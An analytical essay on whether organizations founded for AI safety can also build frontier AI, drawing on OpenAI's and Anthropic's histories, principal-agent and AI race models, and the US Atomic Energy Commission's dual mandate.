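# Risks when safety-focused organizations also aim to build frontier AI

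## Why organizations founded for safety build advanced AI

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Both began with the declared mission of preventing serious harm from advanced AI, and their founders chose to pursue it by developing the technology themselves. Critics doubt that one organization can do well at both building advanced AI and preventing harm from it, and Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, which raised a record $81.3 billion, strengthened that doubt. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), legal experts warned that concern for the share price may cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model.

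The frontier moves as models improve, so lawmakers have looked for something they can measure. In its analysis of a 2025 bill, the California Assembly described frontier models as the largest and most powerful AI systems. The resulting law covers general-purpose models whose training and later modification took more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Computation on that scale is expensive, and much of the argument about safety missions concerns this expense, because organizations must keep raising money to stay at the frontier.

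### What the founders feared

In 2015, before OpenAI existed, its future chief executive Sam Altman wrote in the blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought such a system was more likely to wipe people out through indifference than hostility, while pursuing some other goal, because most goals, taken far enough, could use resources that humans need.

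Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes a similar argument, comparing people who supervise a system more competent than themselves to a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves, which is much harder than the reverse. It also warns that rapid progress could disrupt economies and the balance of power, and that competition could push companies or nations to release untrustworthy systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism by people who misuse AI.

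### Two organizations, one plan

OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit in December 2015. In its announcement, OpenAI (2015) argued that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and that the world would then need a leading research institution willing to put a good outcome for all ahead of its own interest. OpenAI hoped to become that institution.

Altman had given a blunter reason in a private message to Elon Musk, who became OpenAI's co-chair. He wrote in May 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be better for "someone other than Google" to develop it first. *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, published by the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, reproduces the message from court records.

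OpenAI's donors pledged $1 billion, and its founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. But in July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, told Musk in an email that OpenAI had to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, to 5,000 as soon as possible, and then increase its hardware spending exponentially every year (OpenAI, 2024).

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. It defined AGI as AI that acts largely on its own and does most economically valuable work better than people can. OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead.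 That promise makes sense only if building AGI is a means to the mission and OpenAI would stop building it when the mission required.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president for research and had written most of its Charter, Time reported in 2024. At least nine colleagues left with him and his sister Daniela, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Anthropic (2021) introduced itself as "an AI safety and research company" and planned to spend its first $124 million on computationally intensive research into large AI systems that people could steer, interpret and rely on. Amodei said the goal was to make AI systems "more capable" as well as more reliable, and then to deploy them.

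### The case for building

Anthropic's main argument in 2023 was that safety researchers make progress by testing ideas on real systems, and that small systems are inadequate for this. Some of the most serious dangers may appear only in models near human level. Some safety techniques work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for having a model help supervise its own training. Researchers also need to see how a technique's effects change as models grow. If large models do turn out to be very dangerous, someone will need to have one to prove it.

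Much of the argument's strength comes from not depending on how hard the safety problem is. In Anthropic's account, the company's choices matter less if safety turns out to be easy. If the problem is hard but solvable, frontier research helps to solve it. If it cannot be solved, the same research provides the evidence for raising the alarm and halting development.

None of this shows that a safety organization must own a frontier model, since researchers could in principle work on someone else's. Anthropic argued in a footnote that it has to develop its own because using a model from outside, as a customer does, is not enough to study its internal workings or retrain it. The research argument depends heavily on this claim. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so. Such evaluators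 check safety practices and do not run large training experiments of their own. But the more access they get, the less the research argument requires a safety-focused organization to also be a competitor.

A different argument starts from the premise in Altman's email that the technology is coming anyway. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the current version. Many actors can build powerful AI, and the size of the risk depends on how carefully they train a model, which safeguards they add, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. On this view, a careful builder lowers the total risk, and abstaining would leave development to others. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

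This argument assumes that advanced AI is coming anyway, and that assumption becomes weaker as the company succeeds. A small newcomer in 2015 or 2021 could reasonably treat the pace of the field as given, but a company at the front helps set that pace. Some of the progress it treats as inevitable is therefore a result of its own work.

The remaining argument is that building frontier AI gives a safety-focused organization influence over other companies and over law. Amodei calls the first kind of influence a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that a safety practice is affordable and market forces spread it. When a candidate picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he says, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Influence over law was part of OpenAI's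 plan from the beginning too. According to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, Altman suggested in June 2015 holding back a letter on AI regulation until the new lab was under way, when he could present it as the thoughts of someone doing the work. Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) set out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety requirements.

There is some evidence that safety-focused developers influence competitors and lawmakers. Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to its own within months of its publishing one in 2023, and that California, New York and the European Union later began to require such frameworks. This timing is consistent with Anthropic's influence but doesn't prove it, because competitors and legislators had their own reasons to act. *Comments on Anthropic's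 Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long and hostile critique by a pseudonymous writer, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. Anthropic also reports that it had hoped its tests for dangerous capabilities would build agreement about the risks, but that they mostly did not.

OpenAI further argues for releasing models as well as building them, an approach it calls iterative deployment. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) argues that society has to experience each level of AI capability in turn, understand it and adjust before the next one arrives. He does not present this as the only safety strategy, and he adds that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone.

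### How the aims could conflict

An organization that builds frontier AI for the sake of safety has a dual mandate to advance the technology and to restrain it. Building brings in revenue, investment and recruits, and its results are easy to see. Successful safety work is harder to see because its result is that something bad didn't happen. Critics fear that, over time, the organization will keep talking about its safety mission but base its decisions on what helps it build.

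Attention and money may go to building AI rather than to making it safe. Testing a finished model delays its sale, and Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told Time that the two were "at least theoretically in tension". Jan Leike, who left OpenAI's safety leadership in May 2024, complained that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Commercial pressure can begin before there is a product. In a September 2017 email exchange that Internal Tech Emails reproduces, Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman admitted that the prospect of financial return within two or three years had been driving their decisions about who would control OpenAI. But companies can resist this pressure. Anthropic had a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. If building does draw resources away from safety, the effect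 should be visible in budgets, in the computing power that safety teams receive, and in the time a company allows for testing.

A company's judgement of its own product may be biased, even if it spends heavily on safety and its staff are sincere. The people deciding whether a technology is too dangerous to sell have spent years working on it and own shares in the company. NPR put the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at about $232 billion after the listing. Bias does the most damage when the evidence is unclear, and Anthropic says it often is. The company reports that some models came close to a danger threshold and that tests could not establish whether they had crossed it. Anthropic says it erred on the side of caution in those cases, but an outsider would want to know whether independent judges would have made the same decisions given the same evidence. In *Who Should Pace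 the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all when the company proposing the rules is ahead of its competitors.

One more competitor may speed up the race, since each strong new model gives rivals a reason to hurry. Because this harm falls outside the company, neither a generous safety budget nor impartial judgement would prevent it. The labs do not deny this. OpenAI's Charter warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it must avoid a situation in which safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes that Anthropic's record justifies the tradeoff. The disagreement with critics is largely about whether the better practices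 that a safety-minded leader spreads outweigh the time everyone loses when the field speeds up.

In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's 2023 essay, Matuschak objects that the essay never discusses the incentives of founders, funders or employees, all of whom would face strong pressure to accelerate. This is a fair criticism of the essay but a less fair one of the organizations, whose founders tried to guard against such pressure through legal structure and, later, written rules.

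### Nonprofits, public benefit corporations and scaling policies

A nonprofit may earn a profit, but it has no owners to pay it to, and its directors must serve its stated purpose. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter by legal scholars, former employees and others against OpenAI's plans to restructure, stresses that the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it holds its charitable assets, can enforce the directors' duty. These officials answer to the public and can go to court if the directors neglect the mission. However, a nonprofit can struggle to raise enough money. Donors gave OpenAI $130.5 million, far less than the billions it came to think it needed.

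A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that can sell shares, but its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic took this form, and OpenAI has since moved its business into a public benefit corporation whose board the nonprofit appoints. The form mainly protects directors who want to put safety first, by making it harder for shareholders to sue them for doing so, and does little to compel other directors to do the same. Israel told Time that he knew of no way for the public to sue over a neglected mission, and called the arrangement "a flexibility, not a mandate". Anthropic has tried to partly address this with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board.

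A scaling policy is a lab's published rules on which safeguards it will have as its models become more capable. Anthropic issued its first version in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make biological weapons, the company had to add stricter protections against misuse and theft of the model. The purpose was to decide which safeguards were needed before a finished product and a launch date could influence the decision. But the policy is voluntary, and Anthropic can change it, as it has done.

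### The evidence

No single kind of evidence can test all three claims. Economic theory can show whether ordinary incentives lead even well-meaning people to neglect safety, but not how large the effect is in a given company. Government agencies offer a longer record than AI labs. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and its history can show how a dual mandate holds up over decades, although an agency, unlike a company, doesn't raise money by selling shares. Statistical studies of agencies and nonprofits can show whether a pattern is common or limited to a few notorious cases.

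The labs' own record shows what they promised and what they did when keeping a promise worked against their interests. But the claim about racing depends on what would have happened if the labs had never been founded, which their record cannot show. Comparing them with developers that had no founding safety mission helps somewhat, but there are only a handful of companies to compare. Legal analysis can establish who has the power to stop a launch, but not whether those people would use it despite a falling share price and opposition from colleagues and investors. So far, there have been few occasions to see what they would do.

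## What economic theory predicts

Paying people for measurable results can lead them to neglect duties that are harder to measure, which is known as the multitask problem. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, for example, the scores may rise while writing and creative thinking get less attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from this example and build a general theory of jobs with several duties. The problem could easily arise in AI labs, because benchmark scores and sales figures measure capability much better than anything measures safety.

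### Dividing ten units of effort

In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and this effort has personal downsides such as fatigue. The employer cannot observe the effort. It sees only a measure of each task's results, equal to the effort on that task plus random noise, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus based on each measure. The worker dislikes uncertain income, so the noisier a measure is, the more the employer has to pay the worker to accept a bonus based on it.

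If the tasks don't affect each other, the best bonus for each is the value of one more unit of effort divided by 1 + *rkv*. Here *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, *k* is how quickly extra effort becomes more tiring, and *v* is the variance of the noise.

Suppose a lab's work is worth twice the product of its capability effort and its safety effort, so that neither is any use without the other. With five units of each, the work is worth 50, and one more unit of either would add 10. If *r* and *k* equal 1, and the variance is 0.25 for capability and 4 for safety, the formula gives a bonus of 8 per unit for capability and 2 for safety. The lab values the two equally but pays four times as much for capability because the noise is greater for safety.

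A team then has ten units of effort to divide under those bonuses. If the two kinds of work are interchangeable to the team, each unit moved from safety to capability earns it 6 more at no extra personal cost, so all ten go to capability and the lab's work is worth nothing. In general, workers increase their effort on a task until the bonus equals the personal cost of one more unit. When effort is interchangeable, that cost is the same for both tasks, so people will do both only if the bonuses are equal.

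Most people tire of doing only one thing, which makes the result less extreme. Suppose the personal burden is half the sum of the squares of the two efforts. The team then shifts effort until 8 minus its capability effort equals 2 minus its safety effort. It puts 8 units into capability and 2 into safety, and the lab's work is worth 32 instead of 50.

Raising the safety bonus to 8 would restore an even split, but the team would want 128 in compensation for the risk, more than twice what the work is worth. Weakening the capability bonus costs less. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract can be a flat wage with no bonus, even for workers who don't mind risk. A flat wage works because people do a certain amount of work willingly and will divide that effort as the employer asks.

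Workers who want exactly what their employer wants don't need a bonus. This is encouraging for a lab that recruits people who worry about AI, but less so if the lab also gives them valuable shares, because a share price responds to sales long before it responds to a disaster that may never happen.

There is some evidence that employers behave as the theory predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite McDonald's and Burger King. Franchisees pay at most 10 percent of sales in royalties and keep the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus based on sales or profit. Franchisees also own the long-term value of the business, so they have a reason to protect it. This evidence does not measure how large the effect is in an AI lab.

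Employers can also use rules instead of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that restrictions become more useful as performance becomes harder to measure, and they use this to explain why bureaucracies are rigid. A scaling policy that bars a launch until certain safeguards are ready is one such rule. It can work without anyone measuring safety effort, but someone has to enforce it when a launch is worth a lot of money.

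### Separate jobs and opposed advocates

The model also shows that an employer dividing many small tasks between two equally able workers does best by giving each task to only one person, with the easily measured tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure tasks in the other. The employer can then pay a strong bonus for the measurable work without drawing effort away from the rest. In the example above, one person would put five units into capability for a bonus and another would put five into safety for a salary, and the lab would get its full 50.

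Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to group tasks, and that producing output and maintaining quality cannot always be separated. This matters for AI because the people who train a model make many choices that affect both its capability and its safety.

The result also concerns separate jobs under one employer. That is a weaker conclusion than structural separation, in which one organization builds a technology and another judges its safety. Separate jobs are enough if the employer's leaders value both tasks properly, but the multitask problem can affect leaders too. Investors and customers reward a lab for what it sells, and a chief executive who responds to those rewards can underfund a separate safety team or overrule it.

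Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, argues that public agencies are especially exposed to the problem because they have several goals, many of them hard to measure. He concludes that they should use weak financial incentives. A lab with a safety mission has goals like an agency's, but it also has shareholders, who will not want weak incentives.

Another argument for separation concerns evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why courts and governments often assign opposing causes to different people instead of asking one impartial person to investigate everything. Suppose a lab must decide whether to release a model, restrict its release, or shelve it. It will release the model if it has evidence only for release, shelve it if it has evidence only against, and restrict the release if it has both or neither. Evidence is hard to describe in a contract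 in advance, so the lab pays investigators according to the decision.

Suppose each search costs the investigator 1 and succeeds with probability 0.6, and the reward is 5 if the lab either releases or shelves the model. A single investigator who searches one side expects 0.6 × 5 − 1 = 2. Searching both sides produces a clear decision only when exactly one search succeeds, which has probability 0.48, so the expected gain falls to 0.48 × 5 − 2 = 0.4. The investigator therefore stops after one search, because a second discovery could cancel out the first. With two advocates, each rewarded only if their own side wins, each expects 0.24 × 5 − 1 = 0.2, so both have a reason to search and the lab gets both sides of the case.

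If the lab could pay directly for each piece of evidence, one investigator would do just as well as two. Advocates also have no incentive to reveal evidence that hurts their own side, a serious drawback that Tirole discusses. His examples include an energy ministry that discovers nuclear power will be expensive. In an AI lab, the builders are often the first to see a model misbehave, so a safety team that relies on what they choose to report could miss the most important evidence. Separation therefore works much better if the safety team can look for evidence itself.

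Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) add in *Sequential Advocacy* that the employer pays less when one advocate searches for evidence first and the other responds. When both search at once and one succeeds, the other can at best bring about a compromise. The employer therefore has to pay for compromises too, and sometimes rewards advocates who did nothing. Taking turns avoids this but slows the decision, so a lab in a hurry to launch will resist it.

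Tirole also gives a reason for the second body to be stricter than an impartial judge. Once a government has spent money on a project, it may well finish it even if costs have overrun, because only the remaining costs matter to that decision. Managers foresee this and take less care. A finance ministry with a narrow mission to balance the budget would cancel some projects that an impartial judge would complete. If the ministry takes control whenever costs overrun, managers have a reason to be careful from the start.

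A lab that has just paid for an expensive training run is in a similar position. Even if it would not have begun the run had it known how the safety tests would turn out, a fair assessment of the benefits and drawbacks may now favour release. A body with a narrower safety mission would be more willing to refuse release, and developers who expected this would have more reason to build carefully.

### When building makes safety work easier

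The analysis so far has assumed that building only competes with safety for people's time. Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow one task to make another easier. Which case applies depends on how one more unit of building changes the personal cost of one more unit of safety work, which economists call the cross-partial derivative of the cost function. If this derivative is positive, the tasks compete; if it is negative, each makes the other easier, and rewarding building also increases safety work.

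For example, suppose a researcher would do four units of safety work without any bonus. If each unit of building makes safety work harder and reduces it by half a unit, a bonus that leads to eight units of building will eliminate the safety work. If each unit of building instead adds half a unit of safety work, the same bonus will raise safety work to eight units. A colleague who only does safety work would do four units in either case. If capability can be measured perfectly and one more unit of either task is worth 10, the best bonus per unit of building is 5 when building reduces safety work and 15 when it increases it. In the second case, the employer should pay more for building than building alone is worth, because the bonus also produces more safety work.

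The formula for the best bonus includes how building a powerful model changes the difficulty of safety research, but not how it changes the research's value. This distinction helps in judging Anthropic's argument that safety research needs frontier models. The point that some dangers appear only in large models concerns the value of the research, so it doesn't meet the condition, which requires that building large models makes safety research easier to do.

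But combining the tasks is better only if building AI itself makes safety work easier for the people who do it, by enough to outweigh the pull of better-rewarded work. If the benefit comes only from access, outside researchers with the same access as employees would find safety work just as easy without facing the competing rewards, so separating the tasks would again be better in the economic model. Theory cannot establish whether building helps this much in practice. The answer probably varies by research topic, since some safety research is closely tied to how a lab trains its models and some needs only a finished model.

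Even when combining the tasks produces more safety work, it may not reduce total danger, because the lab is also building more and its rivals may respond.

### A race to build AI first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability score drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and everyone gets nothing.

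A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds. When *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, and μ and *e* are both 1. If both choose the same safety level, *s*, each has an even chance of winning. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount, say 0.01, becomes 0.01 more likely to win. Winning is worth *s*, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.01 × *s*. But the cut also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 × ½. The two effects balance when *s* is one half. At any higher level, each team would gain by cutting its safety, so both end up at one half. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, although both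 teams would prefer to be safer.

With *n* teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of μ/(*en*), capped at 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A higher μ increases it, because skill then matters more to winning and skimping on precautions matters less. The table below applies the formulas to a few cases with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
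|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

Disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Teams that know they are weak take risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead. Adding a team usually makes disaster more likely too. The exception is when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents. With μ at 3 and enmity at 0.5, adding a third team reduces the chance of disaster from 8.3 to 7.4 percent.

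### Adding a safety-minded competitor

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same motives, which leaves out the case that matters most for OpenAI and Anthropic, in which one team's motives differ from the others'. The next table applies the same rules to that case, with μ at 1 and no team knowing any team's capability, including its own. "Ordinary" teams have an enmity of 1.

| Who is racing | Chance of disaster |
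|---|---|
| Two ordinary teams | 50% |
| Three ordinary teams | 67% |
| Two ordinary teams and one that only wants to avoid disaster | 54% |
| Two ordinary teams and one that never reduces its safety | 50% |
| One ordinary team and one that never reduces its safety | 12% |

A third team that always keeps its safety at 1 is so slow that it wins less than 4 percent of the time. Those wins reduce total risk, but the team's presence also makes the ordinary teams slightly less careful, and the two effects almost exactly cancel out. If the third team lowers its safety to 0.9, total risk rises to just above 50 percent.

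A team that only wants to avoid disaster doesn't care who wins, except that it wants to beat rivals it knows are careless. Taking their behaviour as given, its best choice is a safety level of 0.68, well below full safety, because this gives it a better chance of winning. The ordinary teams react to the extra competition by cutting their own safety from 0.50 to 0.43. With rivals at that level, the chance of disaster would be 57 percent without the safety-focused team and is 54 percent with it. Its members can therefore truthfully say that their participation makes the race safer, given how everyone else behaves. But if they had never entered, their rivals would have been more careful, and the risk would have been 50 percent.

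*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a two-player race. It describes a problem, the "Saviour's Trap", that arises when the players invest different amounts in safety research and so run different risks of building an AI with the wrong goals.

The last row of the table is the strongest argument for safety-minded developers. Replacing one of two ordinary teams with a fully careful one cuts the risk from 50 to 12 percent, since the remaining ordinary team no longer has to cut many corners to win. A safety-focused lab's effect on risk therefore depends heavily on whether it adds a competitor or takes a place that someone else would have filled. The 12 percent case is the better guide if the talent and money behind Anthropic would otherwise have produced another company at the frontier, while the 50 to 67 percent cases are better if they would have been spread over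 existing labs or gone elsewhere. I suspect the truth is somewhere in between, and it could well differ for OpenAI, which entered when the field was much smaller.

A lab's influence on other labs could also determine whether its entry does harm. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets μ as the difficulty of building the technology relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. A lab that discovers easier safety methods and shares them therefore raises μ for everyone, and a lab that builds trust between competitors lowers *e*. Since safety is μ/(*en*), one more ordinary team does no harm if it raises μ/*e* in the same proportion as it raises the number of teams. A team joining two others would have to raise the ratio by half, while a team joining five would have to raise it by a fifth. The "race to the top" is therefore a more plausible defence of joining a crowded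 race than of starting one. If OpenAI kept its Charter's promise to stand aside for a safety-conscious rival, that would also help by reducing both the number of teams and the enmity between them.

### What later models add

The 2013 model reduces a long race to a single choice of safety level. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead follows labs through a period in which AI increasingly automates AI research. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable, while safety knowledge accumulates over time. A catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of every lab, but each lab counts only its own share of the loss. Arriving early also improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

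In Gan's main calculation, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. A shared rule on research spending, set to maximize the labs' joint payoff, would lower the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent and lengthen the period from 18 months to 69. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because Gan fits the model to the 75 percent figure, which comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

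Gan assumes that at a given speed the industry's total hazard doesn't depend on the number of labs, so most of the increase in risk from extra labs comes from stronger competition. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, labs may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs.

Gan's model gives less support than the 2013 model to the idea that a new lab can offset the risk it adds by improving safety research. When safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, three labs race faster, which cancels at least a quarter of the benefit. The risk falls from 75 to 66 percent. If the third lab brought about that improvement, its entry would still raise the risk from 53 percent, the level with two labs, to 66 percent. The result might differ for a lab that made a larger breakthrough or joined four existing competitors.

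One lab's restraint does much less than a common rule because it doesn't bind rivals, which may slow down too or speed up. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves only if the prize for winning is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab would be worth without it, where *N* is the number of labs. The prize must be more than 3 times that value with three labs and more than 15 times with five, so it becomes harder to lead by example as the number of labs grows.

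Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more optimistic about selfish firms. In their model, two firms can adjust their speed at any time, and a disaster becomes possible only when the leader gets ahead of safety knowledge, which grows at a steady rate. Both firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, and each firm has a reason to hold back as long as the other does. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint can persist. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about harm to society, which is what a safety mission is supposed to ensure. The model includes only two firms, so it cannot show what happens when a third joins.

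This model also reverses the 2013 model's finding that teams are more tempted to cut corners when they know more about each other. If firms can hide their most capable systems for a time, restraint becomes harder to sustain, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model choose only once, while firms in this one can respond to what they see, so each knows that breaking away will provoke the other. I find repeated choices more realistic for today's labs, which release new models every few months and watch each other closely. The result suggests that a safety-focused lab could do some good by being open about its internal systems, even though its rivals would learn how far behind they are.

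In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on their opponent's last move and partly on their position in the race. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A simple game is weak evidence about how companies behave, but if labs react the same way, a careful leader's example will encourage its rivals to be cautious, while being behind will make them more likely to develop unsafely.

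## The breakup of the US Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 until January 1975, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was a promotional regulator, an agency that must both encourage and police an industry, in this case nuclear power. Congress abolished the AEC and gave the two duties to separate agencies. The multitask model predicts that officials with both duties will favour the one with visible results, and the AEC's decisions are documented well enough to check whether its officials did.

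### One agency with three jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put five civilian commissioners in charge of a government monopoly. Only the government could own reactors or their fuel, and the AEC's main task was to produce nuclear weapons. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) recounts that major work on civilian uses had to wait until the weapons programme was well established.

A second Act, in 1954, allowed private companies to build nuclear power plants. Congress acted more because it feared the country would lose its technological lead and prestige to the Soviet Union and Britain than because the country needed the electricity. The AEC kept its weapons work and gained two more jobs: promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) concludes that the three jobs were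 in many ways inseparable but incompatible within a single agency.

To promote nuclear power, the AEC offered in 1955 to do research for companies that would build demonstration reactors, to subsidize more research by the companies themselves, and to lend them nuclear fuel free of charge for seven years. It also regulated these reactors, deciding whether they were safe enough to license. A company needed a construction permit first, and an operating licence once the plant was ready. The AEC's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, reviewed each application, and the commissioners made the final decision.

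Congress supervised the AEC through its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had exclusive jurisdiction over atomic energy bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*. From 1951 the committee could also veto the AEC's proposed actions, and the AEC relied on it for protection against the White House, Power Magazine reports. The committee's Democratic majority thought the AEC was too slow, and in 1956 two members proposed a bill requiring the agency to build six pilot plants itself. The bill narrowly failed, but the threat of another one put steady pressure on the AEC to produce reactors. The committee therefore had something close to a dual mandate itself, and was not a neutral judge of safety.

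### A permit for an unproven reactor

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. The site was on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers had much less experience with breeders than with ordinary reactors. The outside experts told the AEC that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there "without public hazard". They also doubted that the utilities could answer their questions in time.

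That June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, assured a congressional committee that the Fermi 1 project was moving fast and mentioned plans to attend the groundbreaking in August, although the AEC had not yet decided on the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed the experts' doubts. The Joint Committee asked for their report, but the AEC offered it only if the committee kept it confidential. It refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) cites the case as an early sign of how hard it was to balance promotion and regulation.

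The AEC's staff were more optimistic than the outside experts because the utilities had promised to run further tests. On August 2 the commissioners approved the permit three to one, with Murray against, and added the word "conditional". Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before reasonable safety requirements had been met, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

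The decision was not reckless, because the permit did not allow anyone to run the reactor, and the utilities still had to resolve the experts' doubts before they could get an operating licence. But by then the plant would be built, and the licence would be harder to refuse for the reason Tirole gives about half-finished government projects. The deciding factor was optimism about questions that nobody could yet answer. Walker and Wellock explain that safety was largely a matter of judgement, while a reactor was a tangible sign of progress, so officials found it easier to assume that safety problems would be solved than that companies would build reactors. This is close to what the multitask model predicts, although the commissioners' rewards were political rather than financial.

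After the dispute, the Joint Committee's chairman, Clinton Anderson, asked the committee's staff whether separate agencies should promote and regulate nuclear power. The staff advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Anderson instead proposed establishing the outside experts' committee by law, publishing its reports on licence applications and holding public hearings on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three ideas but accepted them in 1957 because Anderson had attached them to a bill it badly wanted, which provided $500 million of government accident insurance per reactor.

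### Too few reviewers and a delayed experiment

Utilities ordered four nuclear plants in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection workload grew by about 600 percent and its regulatory staff by about 50 percent, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. The average review of a construction permit went from about a year to more than 18 months. The AEC deserves some credit for making companies wait when it could have approved their plants with little scrutiny. But it also approved reactors far larger than any that had operated before. Oyster Creek, a large plant in New Jersey, began operating in 1969, six years after its owner ordered it. During those six years the AEC issued construction permits for 38 larger plants.

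A reactor's size mattered because its fuel stays hot after shutdown. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt. Engineers had trusted the containment building around the reactor to hold in the radioactivity even if the fuel melted. But in 1967 an AEC task force concluded that the building might fail if the emergency core cooling system, which floods the fuel with water, did not work. Public safety therefore depended heavily on a system that engineers had very little experience with.

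The AEC had been planning since the early 1960s to build a special reactor in Idaho to study this kind of accident. Weak management, a change of design and a shortage of money delayed the project. The AEC diverted funds from this and other safety research on ordinary reactors to developing breeders, over the objections of its regulatory staff and its outside experts. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called the breeder "a priority national goal". This is probably the clearest case of the AEC putting development ahead of safety, because those responsible for development took the money even though those responsible for safety said at the time that they needed the research.

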